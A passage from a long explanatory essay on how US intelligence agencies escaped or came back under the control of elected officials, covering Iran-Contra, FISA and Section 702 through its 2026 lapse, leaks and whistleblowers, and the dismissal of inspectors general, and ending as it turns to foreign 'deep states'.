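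Accounts of what Reagan said at a May 1986 meeting conflict. Alan Fiers, who ran the CIA's Central American task force, remembered him asking whether "Ollie's people" (Oliver North's) could help out with money. According to the official minutes, he asked about private groups that paid for advertisements. North shredded many of the documents that might have shown what Reagan knew.

### The prosecutions

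Walsh charged 14 people, nine of them officials and five private citizens. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* lists 11 convictions, seven from guilty pleas and four from jury trials. An appeals court overturned two of them, North's and Poindexter's. A judge dismissed a twelfth case. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including McFarlane, Weinberger and the two defendants who had not yet been tried, of whom Weinberger was one. Thomas Clines, Secord's arms buyer, was the only defendant who went to prison, for tax offences.

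Congress gave North and Poindexter immunity in return for their testimony. Both were later convicted, but in each case a panel of appeals judges overturned the convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. Granting immunity got Congress a public account quickly, but it also let the two men most responsible for deceiving Congress escape punishment.

Walsh also had to drop his central charge, that North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim had conspired to defraud the United States by defying Congress's controls. The administration had refused to release classified information that North needed for his defence. The executive branch could therefore use secrecy to limit the prosecution as well as Congress's oversight of the operations. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, called the matter a political dispute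 between the executive branch and Congress and accused Walsh of trying to make it a crime.

### Had Congress overstepped?

Six Republican representatives, including Dick Cheney, and two Republican senators had already made a similar case in their minority report of 1987. They admitted that the administration had made mistakes but blamed many of them on an ongoing fight with Congress over foreign policy. They argued that the Constitution gives the president the leading role in dealing with other countries, and that Congress may not use its control of spending to take that role away. They thought the majority's report made things worse by claiming even more power for Congress.

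Their complaint has some merit, because Congress changed the rules so often that a president would have found it hard to conduct a consistent policy. In less than three years, Congress capped aid to the Contras, banned military aid, approved humanitarian aid and then voted to give them $100 million.

The majority replied that the Constitution does not let the president make foreign policy alone. It argued that only policies made through consultation and the democratic process would succeed in the end, according to Shafer's *Report on the Iran-Contra Affair (13 November 1987)*. It found that the two operations shared "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law."

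The minority's theory might have justified openly defying the Boland Amendments. Reagan could have said publicly that he considered the ban unconstitutional, and Congress could then have challenged him. Instead, his staff assured Congress that they were obeying the ban. The theory is also a poor defence of the diversion, because a president's authority over diplomacy does not entitle his staff to spend the proceeds of government property as they like.

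### Whose control did they escape?

The NSC staff had escaped the control of Congress, which voted to stop US aid to the Contras and then believed false assurances that the aid had stopped. They had not escaped the president's control in the same way, because Reagan approved the sales to Iran, wanted the Contras supplied, and could have dismissed McFarlane, Poindexter or North at any time. North's influence depended on his closeness to the White House, whereas the CIA officials who opened Americans' mail in the 1950s were career staff who began without a president's approval.

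Some career officials helped North, including the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica. But others at the CIA and the Pentagon objected to the arms sales to Iran, and North needed Reagan's and Casey's backing to get past them.

But Reagan may have lost control of the diversion too. If Poindexter told the truth, he spent the proceeds of a presidential operation without the president's knowledge, confident he knew what the president would have wanted.

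## How well have the intelligence oversight reforms since 1975 held?

Between 1974 and 1991, Congress and the Justice Department replaced the informal arrangements of the Hoover era with written rules. Most of these rules aim to reduce secrecy by requiring the intelligence agencies to tell someone outside the agency what they are doing.

| Reform | What it requires | Source of autonomy it attacks |
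|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Ryan Amendment (1974) | The president must find each CIA covert action important to national security and report it to Congress | Secrecy |
| Levi guidelines (1976) | The FBI needs specific facts pointing to violence and crime before it fully investigates a domestic group, and the Justice Department reviews its cases | Secrecy; staff who obey internally |
| FBI director's term (1976) | A director serves one term of at most ten years | Long tenure |
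| Senate and House intelligence committees (1976 and 1977) | Permanent committees oversee secret programmes and authorise spending on them | Secrecy |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA (1978) | A judge must approve electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States | Secrecy; staff who obey internally |
| Intelligence Oversight Act (1980) | Agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities and failures | Secrecy |
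| Reporting law of 1991 | The president must approve covert action in writing, whichever part of the government carries it out | Secrecy |

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment made plausible denial much harder, because a president who has formally approved an operation can't easily claim ignorance of it. It also required briefing as many as eight committees. The 1980 law cut the number of committees to two and added an exception. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit advance notice of a covert action to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. The 1991 law closed the gap that the National Security Council staff had used in Iran-Contra.

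The guidelines that Attorney General Edward Levi gave the FBI, like Stone's limits of 1924, were not written into law. Congress debated a statutory charter for the Bureau but never passed one, and later attorneys general loosened the guidelines. Since 2008, agents have been able to open an "assessment" of a person without any factual basis for suspicion.

The ten-year limit on an FBI director's term has held better. No director since Hoover has come close to his 48 years, although Congress gave Robert Mueller two extra years in 2011. The limit does not protect directors from dismissal. President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 and President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017.

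FISA created a special court to hear the government's applications. The government generally has to show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and the judge hears only the government's side. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation* (2023) describes how, in June 1981, President Reagan's attorney general submitted an application for a secret physical search and asked the court to reject it, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over such searches. The presiding judge agreed, in the court's first public opinion. Congress did not bring physical searches under FISA until 1994.

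### Surveillance without the court after 2001

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international calls and emails without FISA orders. The programme, later known as Stellarwind, also collected records of domestic calls in bulk.

The administration at first briefed only the four senior members of the intelligence committees, and later told a few other leaders and the FISA court's presiding judge. The members couldn't consult their staff or outside lawyers. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate the programme under those restrictions, and kept a sealed copy. The law allowed such restricted briefings for covert action, but this programme was intelligence collection.

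The NSA was obeying one elected authority, the president, while most members of another, Congress, knew nothing about the programme. FISA allowed this kind of surveillance only under its own procedures. Bush's lawyers argued that his wartime powers overrode the statute, and no court could rule on the argument while the programme stayed secret.

The first real check on Stellarwind came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of the programme and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. After the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005, Congress and the FISA court regained a formal role, largely by permitting what the NSA had been doing. The administration brought the surveillance under the court in January 2007, and in 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge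 renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), wrote parts of the programme into law.

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records is a harder test of the reforms, because the FISA court approved it from 2006. The court ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all calls in the United States, including the numbers and times but not the content. It relied on a law that let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The congressional intelligence committees also knew about the orders.

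In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The court restricted the NSA's access for several months and then let the programme continue.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Senate intelligence committee, objected to the programme but could not describe it publicly. In a September 2011 letter that PolitiFact reprinted, they warned the attorney general that the public was being misled about the legal authority for domestic surveillance. Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013) notes that secrecy rules limited them to vague warnings. In July 2012 Wyden got permission to say publicly that the FISA court had once found some collection under Section 702 unreasonable under the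 Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

The press published one of the phone orders in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then concluded that the statute didn't authorise the programme, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Congress ended the bulk collection that year. The overseers and the surveillance court's judges had known about the programme for years, but it was corrected only once a wider audience could dispute that court's reading of the law.

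### The CIA and the Senate's interrogation inquiry

The CIA began using waterboarding and other brutal methods on terrorism suspects in 2002. For years it briefed only the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on the interrogation programme. The other members learned of it in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it publicly.

In 2009, after learning that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the Senate committee began a full inquiry. Its staff had to read the documents in a CIA-leased building, on a computer network that the agency supplied. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of that network reserved for the Senate to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of the committee's criticisms. The agency also sent the Justice Department a referral accusing the staff of a crime.

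CIA director John Brennan told the committee's leaders about the search, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, denounced it on the Senate floor that March. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and that the criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department prosecuted nobody.

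But the search didn't stop the inquiry. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of more than 500 pages, concluding that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about the brutality and value of the interrogations. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed important parts of it. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. A permanent committee with its own staff had done the kind of police-patrol oversight that nobody attempted with the CIA's mail opening. But its inquiry began years after the worst abuses, and it depended on the agency for documents and even computers.

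### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FISA court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and later renewed the order three times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that the CIA had previously approved Page as a contact. An FBI lawyer who altered an email about that relationship later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that two of the four orders were invalid.

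The judges couldn't know what facts the FBI had left out, and Page had no lawyer there to supply them. The inspector general then sampled applications from other cases and found apparent errors in all 25 files he could examine. The Justice Department told the court that nearly all the errors were minor, so the sample is better evidence of careless record-keeping than of widespread deception.

Some opponents of a warrant requirement for Section 702 cite the Page case to show that warrants don't help. Locke Step's blog post *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* argues that the case shows they do, since investigators could count the errors only because FBI agents had sworn to a detailed application. This is partly persuasive. The paperwork made a later correction possible, but it did not protect Page at the time.

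### Committees with little reason to look

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress is the main cause of weak intelligence oversight. Her first reason is a lack of expertise, since intelligence is technical and few members have any experience of it when they arrive in Congress. Both chambers originally limited how long members could serve on the intelligence committees, partly to stop them growing too close to the agencies. But the limits also forced members off the committees at about the time they had learned the work. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004, while the House kept one.

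Zegart's second point is that members have little electoral incentive to oversee intelligence. They gain votes by helping constituents and organised groups, few of whom have a stake in intelligence, and they can't issue press releases about classified hearings. Zegart compared committees' records and found the Senate intelligence committee less active than committees such as Banking and Commerce, whose subjects interest powerful groups. The intelligence committees also have limited control over the agencies' budgets, because separate appropriations committees decide how much the agencies receive.

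Public counts of hearings may understate what a committee does in secret, but Zegart's account of incentives doesn't depend on those counts. Secret surveillance prompts few outside complaints, so an intelligence committee has to look for problems itself, and its members gain little from that work.

Jack Goldsmith, one of the Justice Department officials who challenged Stellarwind in 2004, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that lawyers, inspectors general, judges, journalists and Congress watched Bush and Obama more closely than earlier wartime presidents. The cases above give his argument some support. The CIA opened mail for 20 years without any judge, committee or inspector general stopping it, whereas an inspector general exposed the errors in the Page applications within about three years of the first order.

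The bulk collection of phone records fits Goldsmith's argument less well. Counting from Bush's order in 2001, it lasted nearly 14 years, about as long as COINTELPRO. Comparisons like these also leave out any programme that is still secret. They suggest that hiding an illegal programme from everybody outside an agency has become harder, but not that the few who learn of it can stop it.

### What the figure of 278,000 counts

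Under the original parts of FISA, a judge approves each target. Under Section 702, the judge approves procedures for up to a year, and the agencies choose the targets. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Each target must be a foreigner believed to be abroad. But when an American writes to a target, the message goes into the agencies' databases, where the FBI can search for that American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

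An FBI search is supposed to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an April 2022 opinion that the government released in May 2023, the FISA court reported more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

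The figure counts improper searches, not Americans searched for, wiretaps, or messages that agents read. Agents can search for the same person several times. The figure can't be compared with the FBI's annual statistics because it isn't a total for one year and those statistics also include proper searches. The annual totals also depend on the counting method, with published totals for 2022 ranging from 119,383 to more than 200,000.

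The FISA court knew about the problem long before the public did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2023), a digital rights group, says the violations lasted seven years and that the court kept giving the FBI another chance because it saw "promising" steps. A former chief judge of the court described it more favourably, saying that its judges often push back and make agencies modify their requests (Swift 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). Both accounts can be true, because a court can demand many changes and still approve the programme every year.

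### Fewer searches, and doubts about the count

The FBI tightened its procedures, and in April 2024 Congress wrote the new approval rules into law. The law requires the FBI's deputy director to approve certain "sensitive" searches, such as those for journalists and elected officials. It also widened the range of companies that must help with collection. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

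The published number of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises a staff report by the privacy board, which put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5 percent. The staff thought the new rules were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might now be avoiding proper ones too. The fall in searches, which came after the court, the Justice Department and Congress pressed for changes, is the strongest evidence that the reforms can change what an agency does.

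The 2025 increase was about a third. The government's statistical report called it slight, but Wyden (2026) called it significant in a letter urging colleagues to oppose renewal without reforms. Wyden also wrote that sensitive searches had more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI refused to explain why. When the Justice Department's inspector general asked the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of requests to the deputy director, including those he turned down, the FBI replied that this would need more resources.

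The larger reason to doubt the count is that it left out some searches. An FBI tool called the Advanced Filter Function let agents narrow a set of results to particular people who had been in contact with a target. The Justice Department decided that each selection was a new search, and found too few records to tell whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI deactivated the tool. The privacy board's staff reported that the FBI now records and restricts this kind of filtering as separate searches.

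A compliance rate covers only recorded searches. At 98.5 percent, the 7,413 searches of 2025 would include about 110 violations. If agents had also made 1,000 unrecorded searches that broke the rules, the true rate would be about 87 percent. The 1,000 is hypothetical, and no public source gives a real figure. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) makes the general point that the audits and the annual count both miss unrecorded searches.

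The oversight bodies have also become weaker. The press reported in 2025 that the FBI had closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which reviewed the searches. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the inspector general found in October 2025 that the office was understaffed and that the Bureau was folding it into another division. He put compliance at 98.6 percent but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) notes that the privacy board's status was also unsettled in June 2026 because of litigation over the Trump administration's dismissal of its Democratic members.

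### The secret ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using. The ruling is still classified, so public knowledge of it comes from unnamed officials, members of Congress and unclassified talking points. According to press reports, the judge held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that American, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

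Congress received the ruling in April, while it was debating whether to renew Section 702. Members could read it but couldn't discuss its contents in public. Still, far more people had access to it than the handful who heard about Stellarwind, and reading it affected at least one vote. In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, wrote that after reading the opinion and a classified letter from Wyden, he had to vote no.

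Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension of Section 702 in exchange for a promise from the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee to ask for the opinion to be published within 15 days, as Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported. The administration missed that date and then a legal deadline of September 13 to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. On October 26 Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible.

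In the filtering dispute, the agencies could argue about what counts as a search, but the publication rule set a deadline. The executive branch missed it while asking Congress to renew the programme the court had criticised in its ruling.

### A law that lapsed and a programme that didn't

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the agencies would have to justify renewing it. This partly worked in 2026. In late April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that included more reviews of FBI searches but no warrant requirement. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension by 218 to 198, and Section 702 expired the next day.

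The immediate cause was that Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and Trump loyalist, was acting Director of National Intelligence. Some Republicans also opposed the bill because it had no warrant requirement.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the 2008 law, orders already in force stay valid until they expire. The March approval therefore keeps the programme going until March 17, 2027, under the old rules and the court's supervision. In November the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

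Congress wrote the transition rule that lets the agencies continue, so they haven't defied it by doing so. But the rule means that the expiry date puts little pressure on the agencies in the short run. An agency that obtains fresh court approval just before the law expires can keep collecting for most of a year while it lobbies for renewal. The pressure comes mainly from the companies that supply the data, which Clayton said might refuse to cooperate. Two providers had privately warned in 2024 that they would stop cooperating if the law lapsed. The government could ask the FISA court to compel them, and the court could hold them in contempt.

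In a letter of June 6, the two Republican senators who chaired the intelligence and judiciary committees responded to the coming lapse by urging the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. That request is hard to reconcile with the purpose of FISA, which Congress passed to stop presidents from authorising such surveillance alone.

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. The attorney general, the CIA director and Clayton then asked the outgoing Congress to restore Section 702. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted to renew it before the new members arrived. Himes warned the administration that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s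 Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Wyden, by contrast, had never felt so close to real reform.

Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Baratta (2026) described the plan on November 18 in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. More than 25 civil society groups had already objected to it because members would have to accept or reject the whole defence bill without a separate vote on warrants. Trump said he opposed renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. In early December negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

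A federal trial court has held that the Constitution already requires a warrant for these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* says the court applied the requirement even where the original collection was lawful. The judge still let prosecutors keep the evidence, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. If Congress passes nothing before March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, as it did under the original FISA.

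## How far has control depended on whistleblowers and leaks?

Congress wrote most of the intelligence oversight rules of the 1970s after the public had already learned about secret programmes. Whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing, had revealed some of them. Secrets have also come out through theft, official inquiries and leaks, which are disclosures the agency hasn't authorised, whether or not they reveal wrongdoing.

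### How the secrets came out

Christopher Pyle, an Army captain, learned about the Army's surveillance of civilian protesters while teaching at its intelligence school in Maryland. He described it in the Washington Monthly in January 1970, after leaving the service. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights investigated, and Pyle helped it find other former agents who would talk.

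On the night of March 8, 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who handed them back to the FBI. The Washington Post published a story against the attorney general's wishes. One stolen document contained the unexplained word COINTELPRO. The government released documents that began to show what it meant only in December 1973, after Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued.

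The CIA itself compiled the file that lay behind its scandal. In May 1973 its director, James Schlesinger, angry that nobody had told him about letters the agency had received from one of the Watergate burglars, ordered employees to report anything that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their reports formed a file of about 700 pages, later known as the "Family Jewels". William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger, told the CIA's oral history programme in 1988 that he had briefed a few senior members of Congress but not the White House. Representative Lucien Nedzi suggested publishing the file, but Colby persuaded him not to.

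Seymour Hersh of the New York Times pieced together parts of the story from several sources and published it in December 1974. Colby thought Hersh could not have written it without the internal review. Colby had agreed to see Hersh, hoping to tone the story down, but Hersh took his admission of a few small breaches as confirmation. He attributed the leaks of this period to reporters collecting fragments from people who each believed they were giving away nothing important, rather than to flagrantly disloyal staff.

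In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a private contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of classified files. These included the court order for telephone records that the journalists published that June. USA Today had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting such records, but the government would not confirm the report, which was much easier to dismiss than a copy of the court's order.

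| Programme | Began | Became public | Time before exposure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army files on civilians | Mid-1960s | January 1970 | About 4 or 5 years | Former insider |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | March 1971 | About 15 years | Outsiders, by burglary |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | December 1974 | About 21 years | Reporter with inside sources |
| Operation CHAOS | 1967 | December 1974 | About 7 years | Reporter with inside sources |
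| NSA telegram collection | 1947 | 1975 | About 28 years | Official inquiry |
| NSA bulk phone records | 2001 | June 2013 (unconfirmed report in 2006) | About 12 years | Insider |

Only the Army files and the phone records came out mainly because one insider decided to disclose them. Colby recalled that some CIA officers had also worried between 1968 and 1972 that their agency was exceeding its charter. Richard Helms, then the director, called together a group of younger officers and told them that the president had asked for the work on student unrest.

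Public exposure also came too late to stop the mail opening. The CIA had ended it nearly two years earlier, in February 1973, because the chief postal inspector refused to go on cooperating without approval from a higher authority.

### How likely is a leak?

Suppose n people know a secret, and each independently has a probability p of disclosing it in a given year. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of exposure that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, this is about 63 percent for 100 people and 10 percent for 10. Over ten years, the chance for the group of 10 also rises to about 63 percent.

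Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from three real cases. He counted 30,000 people over six years for PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme that Snowden exposed; 6,700 people over 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and 500 people over six years for flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out within the time it lasted, and got values of p from about 4 in a million to 2.45 in 10,000. Even the highest is about one-fortieth of the 1 percent in the example.

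Grimes's range for p is too wide to be much use for prediction. With 1,000 people and ten years, the simple formula gives a 4 percent chance of exposure at his lowest value and 91 percent at his highest. Much of the uncertainty comes from the head counts. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, as Grimes acknowledged, and he deliberately chose high numbers to get a cautious estimate of p. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, the estimate for that case would be 30 times higher. Tuskegee is also a doubtful example of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

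His equations also have problems. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that affected groups whose size changes over time, and left his conclusions unchanged. But the equations also cap the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. Under that cap, even a conspiracy of a million people who were all likely to talk would take about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

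The assumption that people act independently is harder to correct. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, and one person's disclosure can encourage others, as Pyle's did. Suppose nobody ever leaks in half of all agencies, and p is 2 percent in the other half. The average p is still 1 percent, but the chance that a secret known to 100 people comes out within a year falls from 63 to 43 percent.

COINTELPRO suggests that p can be very low in a disciplined agency. If 1,000 agents knew about the programme for 15 years and none disclosed it, p was probably below 1 in 5,000. The figure of 1,000 is a guess. The public learned of the programme from burglars, and neither formula includes them.

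### The secrets that stayed secret

Grimes worked only from secrets that had come out. He accepted that this might make his estimate of p too high, though he thought his large head counts more than offset this. The same selection problem affects the table of exposed programmes and most of what anyone can say about agencies that escaped control.

Suppose a government runs 100 illegal programmes for ten years each. Each programme has a 5 percent chance of exposure in any year, and those not exposed within the ten years stay secret for good. About 40 will come out, after five years on average. If the programmes never ended, exposure would take 20 years on average. A historian who knew only about the 40 would conclude that secrets last about five years, and would know nothing about the other 60.

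Broad official inquiries give a partial measure of what leaks miss, because investigators open files that nobody has leaked. The Church Committee found that the FBI had opened at least 130,000 letters in eight cities between 1940 and 1966, in a programme that ended nine years before the inquiry began. Together with the NSA's collection of telegrams, this suggests that leaks had missed a substantial part of what the agencies did. No inquiry since has searched so widely for abuses by American intelligence agencies, so there is no good recent measure of what leaks miss.

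The inquiries may have depended on Hersh's story. Colby thought Congress would have done something anyway, because two senators were already seeking a select committee in the autumn of 1974. He thought the investigation would have been calmer, but a calmer committee might also have found less.

### Legal ways to complain

Congress has tried to give insiders an alternative to going to the press through inspectors general, who audit and investigate an agency from the inside and report to both its head and Congress. The 1978 Inspector General Act created 12 such positions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 today. The president appoints those at the large departments with the Senate's consent, while agency heads appoint most of the others. Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't order them.

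The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from most civil servants and investigates retaliation against them. It can bring cases before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which also hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The main intelligence agencies are outside this system.

Intelligence staff have had a separate channel to Congress since the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The act did not ban retaliation. Congress banned it for intelligence employees in 2014 and for contractors in 2018. Snowden could have complained legally in 2013, but he would have had little protection if he lost his job for it. The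 committees also already knew about the phone records programme he would have reported.

The channel did work in 2019, when an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress for weeks. But the inspector general told the committees that it existed, and the complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

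Retaliation is hard to measure because an agency can usually give another reason for a dismissal or a bad posting. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns with the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped the charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Managers can also ignore a complaint. Between 1992 and 1997, according to Grimes, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his FBI superiors about bad forensic work, without result.

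### The dismissal of the watchdogs

In January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and, in words quoted by Reason (2025), "detailed and case-specific reasons", but he gave neither. President Reagan also removed every inspector general, but before Congress had passed the notice rules (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

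Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously violated the act, CBS News reported. She refused to reinstate them because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, was still open in July 2026, and both sides were preparing to argue over what other remedies remained.

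Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, thought the dismissals were probably lawful. He argued that the notice rule was probably unconstitutional but that Congress could limit whom the president chose as replacements (Goldsmith 2025). If he is right, those limits are a more useful protection than the notice rule. But Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that some inspectors general's offices now have political appointees in management roles, which was not usual practice.

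In February 2025 Trump also dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who headed the Office of Special Counsel, and Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. A court kept Dellinger in his job for a few weeks, during which he persuaded the board to halt the dismissals of several probationary workers (Fortune, 2025). An appeals court allowed his removal in March (PBS, *Appeals court allows removal of watchdog agency head fired by Trump*), and he then gave up his case. The same court allowed Harris's dismissal later that month (Michigan Public, 2025).

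The Supreme Court refused to hear Harris's appeal in June 2026, the day after its ruling on the FTC. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss board members at will, and that the board has given up jurisdiction over the dismissal of anyone an agency can describe as an "inferior officer", someone with significant authority who works under a superior.

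The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect such officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lower courts have said it can. In one case, a judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired a career prosecutor, CBS News reported in *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

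For now, a civil servant who wants to report the president's appointees has to rely largely on officials the president can dismiss. That probably makes insiders more inclined to go to the press, even though the law protects them less if they do.

### The case against leaks

Leaks can damage legitimate operations. Colby, a CIA director who favoured cooperating with Congress, said the revelations of the 1970s frightened people around the world who worked with the agency. He said foreigners asked how they could deal with an agency whose secrets ended up in the newspapers. This was his impression, and outsiders can rarely check such claims because the evidence is also secret. Journalists can also hold stories back. At Colby's request, Hersh delayed one about the CIA's attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

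Leakers choose what the public sees, and they may have their own reasons. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, secretly guided the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, and the historian Max Holland argues that Felt was mainly trying to become director. Hoover's FBI gave reporters damaging material about Martin Luther King. Leaks like these can increase an agency's autonomy by giving it more leverage over politicians and critics.

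Leaks are also open to the objection that if any employee may expose a policy that he or she thinks is wrong, elected leaders lose control of their staff, much as they do when an agency ignores orders. Snowden was unelected, and the phone records programme he exposed had been accepted by a president, a court and two congressional committees.

This objection has little force against Pyle or the Media burglars, because most of Congress didn't know about what they revealed and so had made no decision for them to override. It has more force against Snowden. For the phone records, the usual reply is that he gave the decision back to elected politicians. Most members of Congress and nearly all voters had been unable to debate the bulk collection before he disclosed it, and Congress voted to end it in 2015. But that reply doesn't justify disclosing the many files he also took on surveillance of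 foreign targets, which is the NSA's ordinary job.

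## When have security services outside the United States become states within states?

Exposing what an agency has done restores control only where elected politicians are strong enough to act on what they learn. Congress was strong enough in 1975 and 1976. The White House obstructed its inquiries, but no general threatened it for investigating. In some other countries, security services have helped choose the governments that were supposed to direct them.

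People call a security service a "state within a state" when it has so much autonomy that elected leaders can't reliably give it orders, choose its head or punish its crimes. Pakistan's main intelligence agency comes closest, though the army controls it. Turkey and Italy had secret networks that spanned several agencies. South Korea's services have mostly worked for presidents against everybody else. Canada's service broke the law for years, but the government could still abolish it.

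### Turkey and the "deep state"

The phrase "deep state" comes from the Turkish *derin devlet*. By the 1990s Turks used it for a suspected alliance of army officers, police, intelligence officials, judges and gangsters who protected what they saw as the national interest, whoever was in office. The suspicion was older than the phrase. Bülent Ecevit said that when he was prime minister in 1974, he learned of a secret army unit only because the chief of staff asked him for money to run it. The United States had paid for the unit until then.

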